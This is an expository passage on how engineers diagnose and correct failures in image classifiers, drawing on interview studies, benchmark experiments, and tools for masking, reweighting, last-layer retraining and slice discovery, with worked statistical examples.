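Suppose a team believes that stools cause its model to miss kitchens. It adds 200 photographs of kitchens with stools to the training data, retrains the model, and finds that recall for kitchens has risen from 80% to 86%. Adding 200 kitchens without stools might have raised recall just as much. The rise might also be partly due to chance, since training involves randomness, such as the order of the images, and two models trained on the same data can differ by a few points. To separate these explanations, the team would have to train another model with 200 extra kitchens that have no stools, and preferably repeat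 both trainings several times.

Even a real improvement does not show that the fault is gone. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of students debugging machine-learning code with ChatGPT, points out that people usually don't know how well a model could ideally perform on a dataset. A recall of 86% may be the best the dataset allows, or far below it.

A team that gets a working model may not care which explanation of the failure is true. The cause matters more when the fix takes a lot of work. The engineers Yuan and colleagues interviewed often had to ask other teams to collect or label images, which took considerable time and might not help.

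Only three Delft participants tested a hypothesis without retraining. They found or altered images so that they contained only the features in question, or everything except those features. To check whether the model associated kitchens with the colour white, Participant 17 would cover everything in an image that was not white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" increased. If it did, the team might need more images of kitchens in other colours. Balayn and colleagues think such tests are probably more efficient than retraining for every hypothesis, but participants found them difficult.

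### Are the stools to blame?

Suppose somebody goes through the 100 kitchens in the test set and notes which have stools.

| | Misread | Recognised | Total | Share misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens with stools | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Kitchens without stools | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |

Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If stools had nothing to do with the errors, a random 20 of the 100 kitchens would include 12 or more misread ones only about seven times in a million. Even if the person had checked a hundred kinds of object before noticing the stools, the probability of finding a gap this large by chance would be below one in a thousand.

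But something else about the kitchens with stools could be causing the errors. In the first section, the model misread 12 of 20 dark kitchens and 8 of 80 bright ones, the same counts as for kitchens with and without stools. If the dark kitchens are also the ones with stools, counting errors in this test set can't show whether the cause is the darkness or the stools. The team would need bright kitchens with stools and dark kitchens without them.

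Often two properties overlap only partly, and then the team can compare like with like. Stools tend to stand at a breakfast bar, and a kitchen with a breakfast bar often opens onto a dining area. Suppose 30 of the 100 kitchens have a dining table in view:

| | With stools | Without stools |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table in view | 12 of 18 misread (67%) | 8 of 12 misread (67%) |
| No dining table in view | 0 of 2 misread | 0 of 68 misread |

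The totals are the same as before, but the stools no longer make a difference. The model misreads two thirds of the kitchens with a dining table in view, whether or not they have stools. A team that had collected more images of kitchens with stools would have been addressing the wrong cause, though it might have improved the model anyway, because most of those kitchens would have had dining tables too. Since the test set has only two kitchens with stools and no table, the team should look for more of them before ruling out the stools.

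### Covering the stools

Masking, or covering part of an image, has an advantage over counting because it leaves the lighting and the rest of the room unchanged. The team could cover the stools in the 12 misread kitchens and run the model again. It should also cover a patch of floor of the same size in each picture, to measure the effect of covering itself. If the model recognised 9 of the 12 as kitchens with the stools covered, but only 1 with the floor covered, that would be good evidence that the stools contribute to the mistake in those pictures. If the dining table were responsible, covering the stools should have little effect, and covering the table should have more.

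After the experiment, the team would still have to check the training images to learn why the model responds to stools. Stools might appear mostly in dining rooms in those images.

Masking can also mislead, because a photograph with a black patch is unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this by blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs given to a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from the same family as the one in the Delft scenario. When they removed half of each picture at random, the model tended to give one of a few unrelated answers, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares. Even when the researchers removed the least relevant regions first, the model's answers changed quickly, and they were mostly unrelated to the picture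 once a quarter of it was covered.

Black patches could also bias a room classifier, and the bias would be harder to notice because the classifier has no "crossword puzzle" class. If the patches pushed it towards "kitchen", the team would see its answers improve and conclude that the stools had caused the errors. If they pushed it towards "dining room", the team might dismiss stools that did matter. The control patches on the floor help to detect this bias but do not remove it.

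The colour used to fill the patch also affects the result. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that filling with the dataset's average colour may leave information behind where the pixels were already close to it, and that blurring may not destroy the information. Pale stools could still be detectable after either treatment. The outline is another problem, since the model may still detect a stool from the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that masks alone reveal a great deal about an image's class. Covering a plain rectangle avoids revealing the outline but also hides some of the counter or floor.

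Jain and colleagues recommend a different kind of network for such experiments, the *vision transformer*. It divides the picture into squares and handles each as a separate item, so an engineer can leave squares out instead of painting them black. In their experiments, a transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one when large parts of the image were missing. Training a ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out also reduced the problem, but a team that retrains is then examining a different model from the one that failed.

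Painting over parts of an image can mislead a team even when the model is a transformer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model classified it as healthy, although the tumour was still visible.

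Their remedy leaves the model as it is and corrects its output. If z is the list of scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table of numbers and b a list of them. The researchers choose these numbers so that the corrected answer on a masked image agrees as closely as possible with the model's answer on the complete one. For five rooms, this means fitting only 5² + 5 = 30 numbers. The correction reduced the bias on several sets of medical data, including X-rays and tissue images, and was competitive with costlier methods such as retraining.

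This complicates diagnosis, however, because some of the masks used in fitting will cover something important, and the method is still fitted to reproduce the model's original answer. A team measuring the effect of hiding an object should therefore compare results with and without the correction. Real photographs of similar kitchens with and without stools, if the team can find them, avoid the problem of artificial patches, though they will differ in other ways too.

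### Diagnosis in other projects

Later studies also rely mainly on engineers' accounts of their work, so they share some of the weaknesses of the Delft interviews. They agree with those interviews that engineers tend to skip testing their hypotheses. The seven vision engineers whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed seldom validated theirs. They tended to change the model, the data or the metric directly and then judge whether the improvement was large enough. Sometimes they acted on a handful of bad images.

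Six engineers then tried the researchers' software on public datasets. One of them examined a group of 109 images, mostly of fruit in markets, on which an object detector performed badly. She compared the model's boxes with the labelled ones and found that the labels were inconsistent, because some boxes enclosed a single banana and others the whole pile. She then searched the dataset for "fruit in market", which found 77 of the 109 images. The detector did significantly worse on these than on the other 32, where its performance did not differ significantly from that on the dataset as a whole. With only 32 images, the last comparison could easily have missed a real difference, but the engineer had tested her idea without training a model. She had also found a fault in the data that changing the model's architecture would not have fixed.

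Another engineer came across a version of the stool problem while checking whether a face-reconstruction model worked equally well for all ages. The children's faces it reconstructed badly often had hats or sunglasses, while the older people mostly appeared in plain portraits, so the accessories could have caused a gap between age groups.

After release, teams can instead start a diagnosis by asking what has changed. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations, mainly in banking, financial technology and online retail. Their systems were already in use and were not specifically vision systems. When a number looked wrong, the teams worked backwards through the flow of data to find a cause, such as a new version of the code or a table that had not updated. In two sessions,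 participants had automatically generated diagrams of this flow. In five, they described tracing faults by hand, and one team took about two weeks to trace a problem to a changed setting in the data source.

An engineer who takes over the intern's room classifier can't look for what changed since it last worked, because nobody knows whether it ever worked. The focus groups also dealt mostly with broken data processing, whereas the Delft study dealt with faults in the design. The focus groups neither support nor contradict the experts' order of elimination, but they suggest that a team should keep a record of how it processed its images. One focus-group team discovered only after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

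Some newer tools automate the search for a hypothesis. The software by Yuan and colleagues gives a language model written descriptions of the ten worst and ten best images in a group, and prompts it to list ten things more common among the worst. *DeepFix* (2026) uses several AI agents to turn the results of automatic data checks into suggested causes. In one example, it reported differences in how two sets of images had been taken, based partly on a brightness gap of 0.42 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

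If the Delft participants had had any users' photographs, a check like this could have alerted them that those photographs were darker than the web images. They would still have needed to test whether brightness was causing the errors, for example by darkening some of the web images and rerunning the model.

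## How do teams fix a model, and do the fixes hold?

Many of the Delft participants corrected a model before they knew what was wrong with it, because they used the correction to test a possible cause. Balayn and colleagues sort these corrections into four types: changes to the data, to the training parameters, to the model, and to the setup around the model. Corrections of any type can cause new failures.

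### Changing the data

The easiest change is augmentation, which takes a few lines of code and no new photographs. It mainly addresses overfitting. Participants who had no experience with explanations chose it, as did experts who did not want to look closely at the contents of the images.

However, augmentation can harm some classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) examines random cropping, in which the training program cuts out part of each picture and enlarges it. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, strong cropping lowered the accuracy of some classes by up to 20% compared with milder settings. Accuracy fell because cropping made images of different classes more alike. In the room classifier, a tight crop of a kitchen might contain only a table and two chairs but keep the label "kitchen". Earlier researchers had tried augmenting only the classes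 that benefited, but this did not solve the problem.

Some experts also suggested larger images or different scaling. Larger images help if a hob has shrunk to a few grey pixels, but doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels to process.

Participants who suspected that a model relied on an irrelevant feature wanted to add or remove images containing it, or hide it. If cats appeared only in images of dining rooms, Participant 11 would detect and mask them. But the masks would then appear only in those images, so the model could learn to recognise dining rooms by the masks instead. To prevent this, the team would have to add similar masks to images of other rooms.

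Even if the team removes a cue cleanly, the model may rely more on another one. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier research in which reducing an image model's reliance on one *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, increased its reliance on others. A team that removes the cats should check whether the model now relies more on televisions.

Participant 5 proposed deliberately labelling some dining-room pictures "kitchen" to disturb the model and even out the classes. The class counts would look more balanced, but the model would learn to confuse the two rooms, which is the error the team wanted to remove.

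### Changing how the model trains

Expert participants changed the loss function so that errors on the model's worst classes counted for more. This can help when the model neglects a class because the class has few images. Participant 9 thought that changing the loss function shifted what the model based its decisions on more easily than adding data did. The method requires no new images, but someone must understand the training process and retrain the model for each attempt.

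The gain for one class can come at the expense of another. Suppose the model cannot tell certain photographs apart, and 40 in every 100 of them are kitchens and 60 are dining rooms. The loss is lowest if the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.4, so it answers "dining room" and gets 60 right. If the team multiplies the loss on kitchens by w, the best probability becomes

p(kitchen) = 0.4w / (0.4w + 0.6)

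With w = 2 this is 0.57, so the model answers "kitchen" every time and gets only 40 of every 100 of these photographs right. Recall for kitchens has improved, but the model now makes 20 more mistakes. That may be acceptable if missing a kitchen is worse than missing a dining room.

Participant 3 would give extra weight to individual images that the model got wrong. This focuses training on difficult cases, but also on mislabelled images, because a correct answer on one of those counts as an error.

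A few participants with some vision experience would adjust the learning rate or batch size, which Participant 7 had found could help a model avoid certain biases. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) provides some experimental support for this. Researchers planted artificial shortcuts in four datasets of small pictures, such as handwritten digits, and found that higher learning rates made the models rely more on the shortcuts, while lower rates encouraged them to learn features that really belonged to the class. The effect may differ with a pretrained network and photographs of rooms.

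### Changing the model, and when more data helps

The experts mainly corrected failures by changing the model itself, for example by choosing another architecture. They sometimes combined this with simple changes to the data. Participants with little vision experience avoided changing the model because they did not know the models well enough. One described this as the point where "I'm hitting a wall".

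Changing a model's architecture can make it rely on irrelevant features. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most and convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, relied on them least. A team that switches from a ResNet to a transformer for better accuracy should therefore check again for reliance on irrelevant features.

Participant 16 said that a team whose model has overfitted can add data if more is available. But in medical imaging, where each scan comes from a patient, the team may be unable to collect more and have to change the model instead, even though that needs an expert. Participant 16 also saw no sense in using a more complex model for a simple task, but thought most vision tasks were complex enough to justify one.

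The training curves help with this choice. The overfitted model in the previous section had a loss of 0.05 on its training images and 1.10 on the validation images. More photographs would make memorising harder and should narrow that gap. An *underfitted* model, which is too simple for the task or has not trained enough, might have losses of 0.90 and 0.95. More photographs would barely help because the gap is already small, so the team needs a larger model or longer training. Adding data can also turn overfitting into underfitting, as with the small network in the previous section that was too simple for 50,000 photographs.

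More photographs from the same web search would not fix the reliance on televisions either, because they would have the same bias. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bedroom photographs show a television. If the team collects 9,000 more from the same source, it can expect about 200 with televisions among 10,000, which is still 2%. The model would have more of these examples to learn from, but they would still make up only a small part of the average loss. If the team instead adds 180 photographs of bedrooms with televisions, it has the same 200 examples in a set of 1,180, or 17%. In the Delft scenario, the training data had no such photographs, so the team would first have to realise that they were missing.

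### Changing the setup around the model

Some participants would leave the model's weaknesses in place and work around them. These workarounds can help even when nobody knows what the fault is. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of them to people with little computer vision experience, although the experience label varies for some participants, including Participant 8, who gave two of the published examples.

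| Correction | How it would work in the room classifier | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for confused classes | A second model decides between kitchens and dining rooms | Two models to train and maintain | The second model cannot recover a kitchen that the first has called a bedroom |
| New classes | The team splits kitchens into narrow and open-plan ones | Relabelling the images | Each new class has fewer training images |
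| Hand-written rules | A weak "dining room" answer becomes "kitchen" if the picture contains certain objects | Writing and updating rules, and detecting the objects | The same objects appear in a dining room |
| Extra features | A mirror detector helps to identify bathrooms | Building the detector | A bedroom has a mirror |
| Referral to a person | Staff label the difficult pictures | Staff time and a delay for the user | A confident wrong answer never reaches them |

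The rule in the table is based on one from Participant 8, who would look for metal combined with black glass, presumably an oven. Participant 8 admitted that changing a model's decisions by hand was "not something that you should do", but would do it to meet a requirement.

Participant 7 suggested both referral and *active learning*, in which people label the images the model is likely to learn most from and the team then trains it on them. Active learning could gradually reduce the number of referrals. But a blind person who needs to know which room they are in may not have time to wait for a member of staff to answer.

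Balayn and colleagues say that the literature does not mention the corrections in this family, though they are useful in practice. Their claim about the literature is too strong, since researchers have studied active learning for decades. Their claim that the corrections are useful rests on the participants' experience, because the interviews did not measure whether any correction worked.

### Faults in reused models

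The corrections so far assume that the code does what the team intended, which may not be true when a team adapts somebody else's model. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (Jiang, Banna and colleagues, 2023) examined defects that people had reported while reusing, copying, adapting or extending published vision models. The study appeared in a software-engineering journal in 2024, but the researchers collected most of the data in 2021.

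The researchers selected 27 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. They considered only closed reports with a fix and at least ten comments, and in most projects took the 20 with the most comments. Of the 427 reports in the sample, 334 described at least one relevant defect, giving 348 defects in total.

| Stage | Defects | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
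| Environment (software libraries and hardware) | 157 (45%) | Problems with library interfaces (73), wrong configuration (39), misuse of graphics processors (24) |
| Training | 90 (26%) | Varied, led by the training configuration and settings such as the learning rate |
| Data pipeline | 68 (20%) | Preprocessing (26), quality of the training data (13), corrupt data (11) |
| Model | 33 (9%) | Starting, loading or saving weights incorrectly (22), network structure (5), layer properties (4) |

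Most defects outside training caused a crash, which alerts the engineer. But 65 of the 90 training defects caused no crash, and the most common symptom at that stage was lower accuracy than expected. Finding the cause can take many rounds of training.

Poor training data accounts for only 13 of the 348 defects, but it may not be rare in practice. Jiang and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier survey in which 95% of participants had experienced trouble with training data. They suggest the figures may differ because 203 of the defects came from people reusing the original code and dataset, often a standard benchmark. The sample also includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported. A model that recognises living rooms by their televisions would probably go unreported, because it runs without error and scores well. The counts therefore cannot show whether the Delft experts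 were right to leave the content of the images until last.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people: two contributors to the projects, four practitioners from industry, and six leaders of a student team at Purdue University that rebuilt seven models for Google. (The paper's abstract counts only eight.) The interviewees described problems that were mostly absent from the defect reports. They often could not tell which version of a published model matched the paper, or which settings its creators had used. One practitioner estimated that dealing with bad data had taken 30% of a project. Another called faults that reduce performance "silent bugs", which go unnoticed until the model is in use.

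The student team could find some of these faults without a full round of training. They loaded the original weights into the rebuilt model, gave both versions the same input, and compared the outputs layer by layer. If the outputs differ by more than a rounding error, the new code is wrong. This did not work for augmentation, which is random, so the students ran a sample image through the old and new processing and compared the results by eye. An engineer taking over the intern's room classifier could use both checks before collecting any photographs.

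When the students had to train a model, they compared metrics after a quarter of the usual training time. By then a model might have reached 70% of its final performance. This is enough to detect a serious mistake, but probably not to show whether a fix has improved recall on images of dark kitchens by five points.

Rebuilding the seven models cost about $105,000 over two years, including $65,000 for computing. A product team that fine-tunes one small network would spend much less, but computing's share of the total shows why engineers want to avoid unnecessary training.

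### Does collecting images for a weak group work?

Benchmarks provide better evidence that particular fixes work, since researchers often have labels for the groups that matter. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested a classifier that recognises blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and does badly on blond men. The researchers added images of blond men to the training data and, as a control that most Delft participants would have skipped, trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen extra images. The targeted images helped more than the random ones, especially on the group with the lowest accuracy. The extra images came from the benchmark's validation set, which already recorded each person's sex, whereas a product team would have to find and label such images itself.

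*HiBug2* (2025) extends the comparison to classifying images, locating points on a body and detecting objects. Its software found the slices on which each model did worst and chose new training images from those slices. These images improved the models more than randomly selected ones did, even where the random ones hardly helped. The researchers measured the improvement on test images they had not used to find the slices.

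Using separate data to find weak slices and to measure repairs matters because a slice may do badly partly by chance. If a team picks the worst of 50 slices and retrains the model without fixing anything, that slice will often do a little better the second time. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same validation set to find the weak slices and to measure the repair, so some of its improvement may be due to chance.

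One method is useful when a team cannot find enough photographs. The team looks for a group that is rare in the data and on which the model is much less accurate than average. For example, people with red hair might make up 3% of the images, and the model might be 60% accurate on them, compared with 85% overall. An image generator then edits existing training pictures, changing black hair to red while keeping the rest of the picture and the label. Because generators make mistakes, such as producing a man with black hair instead of a woman with red hair, two vision-language models check each picture for the intended change and the correct label. The team then trains on the original images and the edited ones that pass.

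Xu and colleagues report far fewer errors on the rare groups and no new faults. They designed the method to avoid two problems with earlier repairs. Fine-tuning a model on images it got wrong could make it worse on images it had handled well, and images generated from a written description could differ from the real data in unintended ways.

Researchers may report that a repair caused no new failures because they didn't look where the failures occurred. Suppose a test set has 20,000 images, including 600 of people with red hair. A repair corrects 100 errors in that group but causes 60 in another group of 600. Overall accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, even though accuracy in the second group falls by 10 points. To notice the drop, a team would have to compare accuracy before and after the repair in every group it cares about.

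Teams can also emphasise the cases a model handles badly during training, without adding new images. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a detector that had difficulty with bicycles partly hidden by a person. The researchers searched the training set for similar cases and gave them more weight. Detection of bicycles improved significantly, but the result covers only bicycles, so detection of other objects may have worsened.

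All these methods need at least a few examples of a weak group to find it. If no bedroom in the data has a television, the software can't measure how well the model handles bedrooms with televisions. Once somebody thinks of that case, they could use an image generator to add televisions to existing bedroom images.

### Retraining only the last layer

A room classifier that relies on televisions may also have learned to detect beds and sofas. If so, the fault lies mainly in how its last layer combines these features. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on images that the original training did not use. For a ResNet-50 that distinguishes five types of room, this takes much less computation than full retraining because it fits 2,048 × 5 + 5 = 10,245 numbers instead of more than 23 million.

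Earlier researchers found that retraining only a model's last layer on new images improved accuracy on the weakest group, even when those images had the same bias as the old ones. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why. They used two text datasets and two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water.

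Retraining the last layer on new images sharply raised accuracy on the weakest group when those images were better balanced than the original ones, but gave no improvement over ordinary training when they were just as unbalanced. The balance of the images explained the results much better than the researchers' first hypothesis, which was that ordinary training made the features of all images in a class nearly identical and that new images avoided this. Their measurements did not support that hypothesis.

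For the room classifier, the team could retrain the last layer on 100 living rooms with a television, 100 without, and the same numbers of bedrooms. A television would then be equally common in both classes, so a last layer that relied on it would do badly. But the team would still have to collect and label the unusual rooms. The method also depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features. Since every living room in the Delft scenario had a television, training on those images did little to make the network learn other features, although its earlier training on ImageNet might help.

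Some versions of the method do not need labels for the groups. One gives each image a weight proportional to

(1 / number of images in its class) × exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label and γ is a number that the team chooses. With γ = 4, a bedroom to which the model gave a probability of 0.10 has about 30 times the weight of one to which it gave 0.95. If the first has a television and the second does not, the weighting makes up for some of the imbalance. Hill and colleagues conclude that this is the main reason the version works.

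The formula is a more precise form of Participant 3's idea of giving extra weight to errors, and like that idea, it also gives extra weight to mislabeled images. A living room wrongly labeled "bedroom", for example, would have a low p and so a high weight. Someone should therefore look at the images with the highest weights before the team retrains.

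## Which tools do teams use, and why are research tools rarely among them?

Several of the repairs in the previous section start with software that finds groups of images that a model does badly on. Researchers had published such software by the time Balayn and colleagues conducted the Delft interviews, but none of the 18 participants mentioned using it. Apart from explanation methods, the only tool they named was TensorBoard, a free program that plots training curves and other measurements. Participant 9 would use it to check for overfitting.

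The explanation methods were all saliency maps except t-SNE, which Participant 4 mentioned as a way to look through images faster. t-SNE draws each image as a dot on a flat chart and places two dots close together if the model represents the images similarly. If the dots for some kitchens appear among those for dining rooms, the model probably has trouble telling those images apart.

Participants may well use more software than they named. They were discussing an imaginary model with no code, and people don't always think to mention programs they use every day. But near the end, the interviewers asked specifically about tools for handling failures, so participants probably didn't leave out many research tools they used regularly.

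Teams had plenty of tools to choose from. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) surveyed those that diagnose a vision model's errors from its inputs and outputs alone. They started with 1,746 publications and ended with 29 tools, 18 of which had public code. One of these, TIDE, sorts an object detector's mistakes into types, such as a wrong class, a badly placed box or a missed object.

Fewer of the 29 suit an image classifier. Eleven handle classification, but the survey lists seven of those as working on generic records and only three on images. To use one of the seven on the room classifier, a team would probably first have to describe each photograph in a table, with columns such as brightness and furniture.

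### Is lack of awareness the reason?

Balayn and colleagues think participants did not use research tools because they did not know about them. Some practitioners lack the knowledge or time to search for them, so the remedy would be to publicise research better.

Parts of the interviews support this. A few participants who had never used explanations wished for what turned out to be a saliency map. Participant 6 wanted to divide 25 mislabelled dining rooms into smaller groups, such as dining rooms with a kitchen in the background, which is roughly what the published software does. None of the participants had learned a process for handling failures in a course; they had picked it up from colleagues, blog posts and experience.

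But many participants struggled to say how they would use the methods even after the interviewers showed them. Those with little vision experience could not say how they would use saliency maps or global explanations. The more experienced participants saw written explanations from SECA, a method unfamiliar to them, and only half could imagine a use for it. They had only a few minutes with some slides, and might have found a use after a day with a working program. Still, if lack of awareness had been the only obstacle, seeing the method should have helped more than it did.

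Some participants also doubted the benefit of these tools. Participant 12 considered automatic searches for blind spots unreliable, and Participant 10 asked why people were so keen to interpret models when they could not interpret their own brains. Balayn and colleagues blame the untested hypotheses on a lack of efficient methods, which publicizing existing tools would not fix.

A team can also have several tools and still not find out why its model is failing. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* motivates its study with a fictional engineer, Alex, who uses TensorBoard and three other products when a model's accuracy drops. The tools flag changes in the data and in feature importance, but they don't show what caused the drop, and Alex spends weeks retraining and adjusting settings. Because the story is invented, it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

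### What other machine-learning teams record

The effort of setting up a tool is harder to study through an imaginary scenario, because nobody has to install anything. The focus groups by Leest and colleagues are more useful here, although they were not specific to vision. The researchers asked teams to go through real incidents and noted what information the teams had recorded.

| What teams recorded | Sessions (of 7) | Example |
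|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the model's predictions | 6 | Share of positive answers |
| Summaries of the inputs the model received | 5 | Share of missing values |
| Actions that followed from predictions | 4 | How often the system intervened |
| Outcomes in the real world | 4 | Share of visitors who buy something |
| Speed and load of the running model | 3 | Response time |
| Diagrams of how data flows | 2 | Which tables feed which |
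| Rules about plausible values | 2 | A user's age is between 18 and 100 |
| A description of the model | 1 | A model card |

The two teams with diagrams got them automatically from dbt and Luigi, programs that manage data processing. Similarly, TensorBoard comes with TensorFlow, a widely used library for training models. Teams also had version histories of their code and settings, but a participant in one session said that nobody automatically compared changes in settings with sudden changes in the predictions, which would have taken extra work.

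Researchers have proposed more ambitious records, such as causal graphs that show which real-world factors influence which inputs. None of the participants had put these into production. The sessions do not show whether participants had heard of them, but the pattern suggests that teams readily use what their existing software provides and seldom build what it lacks. Several participants also had to prioritise, with early-stage teams putting model development ahead of experiments to measure the models' effect on the business.

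Leest and colleagues report that commercial monitoring tools did not solve the problem either, because each covers only part of the system. Some track the model's predictions and others track the data processing, so engineers have to connect the two themselves. Participants in two sessions also complained of too many false alarms. One team reduced these by responding only when several measurements changed together. Another relied on colleagues to notice odd results.

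Leest and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of respondents either had no monitoring tool or had built their own. The figure combines these two groups, so it does little to explain why either had not bought or downloaded a tool.

Four of the seven sessions included teams that compared results between groups, such as customers in different countries. This is easy when the data has a column for the country. Photographs of kitchens don't come with a column recording whether they contain stools, so a vision team has to get that information some other way.

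### Finding weak groups automatically

*Slice discovery* is the automatic search for groups of similar images on which a model does badly. A basic version has five steps.

First, the software turns each test image into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the image shows. The numbers can come from the layer just before the model's last one, which has 2,048 values in a ResNet-50. They can also come from a separate model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP produces vectors for both images and text, and a picture of a dark kitchen should have a vector similar to that of the words "a dark kitchen". Software often measures the similarity of two vectors u and v by the angle between them:

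similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Next, the software groups similar vectors. A common method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software then calculates the model's error rate in each group and lists the worst groups first. To describe a group, it can search many phrases for the one whose vector is closest to the group's average. Finally, a person looks at the images and decides whether the description is right and whether the failure matters.

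Whether the groups reveal a failure depends on the vectors. If the vectors hardly differ between dark and bright kitchens, the dark kitchens will be scattered over many groups, and their high error rate will not show.

### Groups that look bad by chance

Suppose a team has 4,000 test images in 200 groups of 20, and the model gets 10% wrong whatever the picture shows. There are no weak groups to find. On average each group contains two errors, but some will have more by luck. The probability of exactly k errors in a group is

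P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 20. Adding up the probabilities for five or more errors gives 4.3%. Among 200 groups, that makes about nine with an error rate of at least 25%, which is two and a half times the average.

These nine groups would go to the top of the list. They would also look convincing, because the software put similar pictures together. A person who opens one may see 20 kitchens with wooden floors and conclude that wooden floors confuse the model.

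| Errors in a group of 20 | Probability for one group | Expected number among 200 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 8.6 |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| 7 or more | 0.24% | 0.5 |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | 0.08 |

If the team ignored any group with fewer than eight errors, it would avoid nearly all the false alarms but also miss most of the real problems. For example, if the model's true error rate on a group is 30%, three times the average, a sample of 20 images has only a 23% chance of containing eight or more errors.

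The team does better to keep the threshold at five and count errors again on 20 new images from each suspicious group. A group that was just unlucky has a 4.3% chance of reaching five errors again, so on average fewer than one of the nine should do so. The group with a true error rate of 30% would reach five again 76% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the software formed the groups without using information about which answers were wrong. Some methods do use that information. Domino, for example, looks for groups of similar images in which errors are concentrated. This helps it find real weak groups, but it also makes it easier to group images that the model got wrong by chance, so the check on new images matters even more. *GH-ESD* instead describes a possible cause in words, uses a vision-language model to locate the relevant parts of the images, and then tests statistically whether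 the detector does worse there.

### A description can fit the group and still be wrong

A description can also be misleading even when the model does badly on the group it describes. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluated how people make sense of the groups that slice discovery produces. When people found a description that matched most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images matching that description.

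For example, suppose the software finds 20 pictures of kitchens, 12 of which the model misread. Eighteen of the 20 show white cupboards, so somebody labels the group "kitchens with white cupboards". But the test set contains 300 kitchens with white cupboards, and the model misread only 39 of them, or 13%. If it misreads 12% of all kitchens, white cupboards have almost nothing to do with the errors. Something else about those 20 pictures is causing them, and the team would waste money by collecting more pictures of kitchens with white cupboards.

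The remedy is to search the whole test set for images that match the description and measure the error rate on them. The engineer in the study by Yuan and colleagues who suspected that the model failed on "fruit in market" images did this.

In the same evaluation, different people formed different hypotheses from the same group of images. This undermines a common way of judging slice discovery, counting how many images in a group share a description. The researchers suggest that tools could use the disagreement, since several people looking at one group may think of more possible errors than one person would.

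### Barlow and the Microsoft practitioners

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues tried out their tool, Barlow, with people who apply machine learning to vision. Barlow works on one class at a time, such as all pictures labelled "purse". It describes each image with 2,048 features from a second network, which the researchers had trained to withstand small adversarial changes. People can recognise the features of a network trained this way more easily than those of an ordinary one.

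Barlow picks the 20 features that reveal most about whether the model under test was wrong. It then builds a short decision tree, which divides the images by questions such as whether a feature is above or below a certain value. It ranks the resulting groups by

importance = error rate in the group × share of all errors that fall in the group

A group therefore ranks high only if the model does badly on it and it accounts for many of the errors. In one test, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purses. The error rate rose to 41.8% when a feature that looked like a buckle was weak, and these images accounted for 64.1% of the errors. These figures give the group an importance of 0.27. They also imply that the model misclassified only about 21% of purses when the feature was strong.

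This gap is too large to be luck, because Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class. The validation set has only 50 per class. With 50 purses, the same pattern would be about 10 errors among the 24 without a buckle and 5 or 6 among the 26 with one. A tool that can choose from 2,048 features would easily find a gap like that by chance. A team with 100 kitchen images in its test set would have much the same problem.

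Even with enough images, Barlow finds only correlations, so the practitioner has to judge whether a missing buckle causes the failures. Purses without buckles might be soft cloth bags that are hard to recognise for other reasons.

The study had 14 participants, all at Microsoft: five machine-learning engineers, four researchers, three data scientists and two applied scientists. In one-hour sessions, they imagined that their team was about to release an ImageNet classifier and wanted to know where it failed and what to do about it. Each participant examined two classes. The first came from a set of five, chosen because online workers had found the important features easy to describe, and the second was picked at random. For each class, participants saw the decision tree, the error rates, example images, and pictures showing where each feature appeared.

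All 14 participants could describe the images in at least one class, and 10 could do so for both classes. The other four had trouble when a feature combined two things, such as sky and wires, or when they could not see how its strength related to the images. They wanted more than five examples.

Participants also identified features the model should not need. One said that a feature for seat belts looked like "a hair detector". Another noticed that the model seemed to recognise water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background, which is similar to the distribution shift the Delft researchers built into their scenario. The participants' most popular remedy was to collect data, and some would increase the model's capacity. Participant 5 first wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training data had a green background, and would add more varied photographs if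 so.

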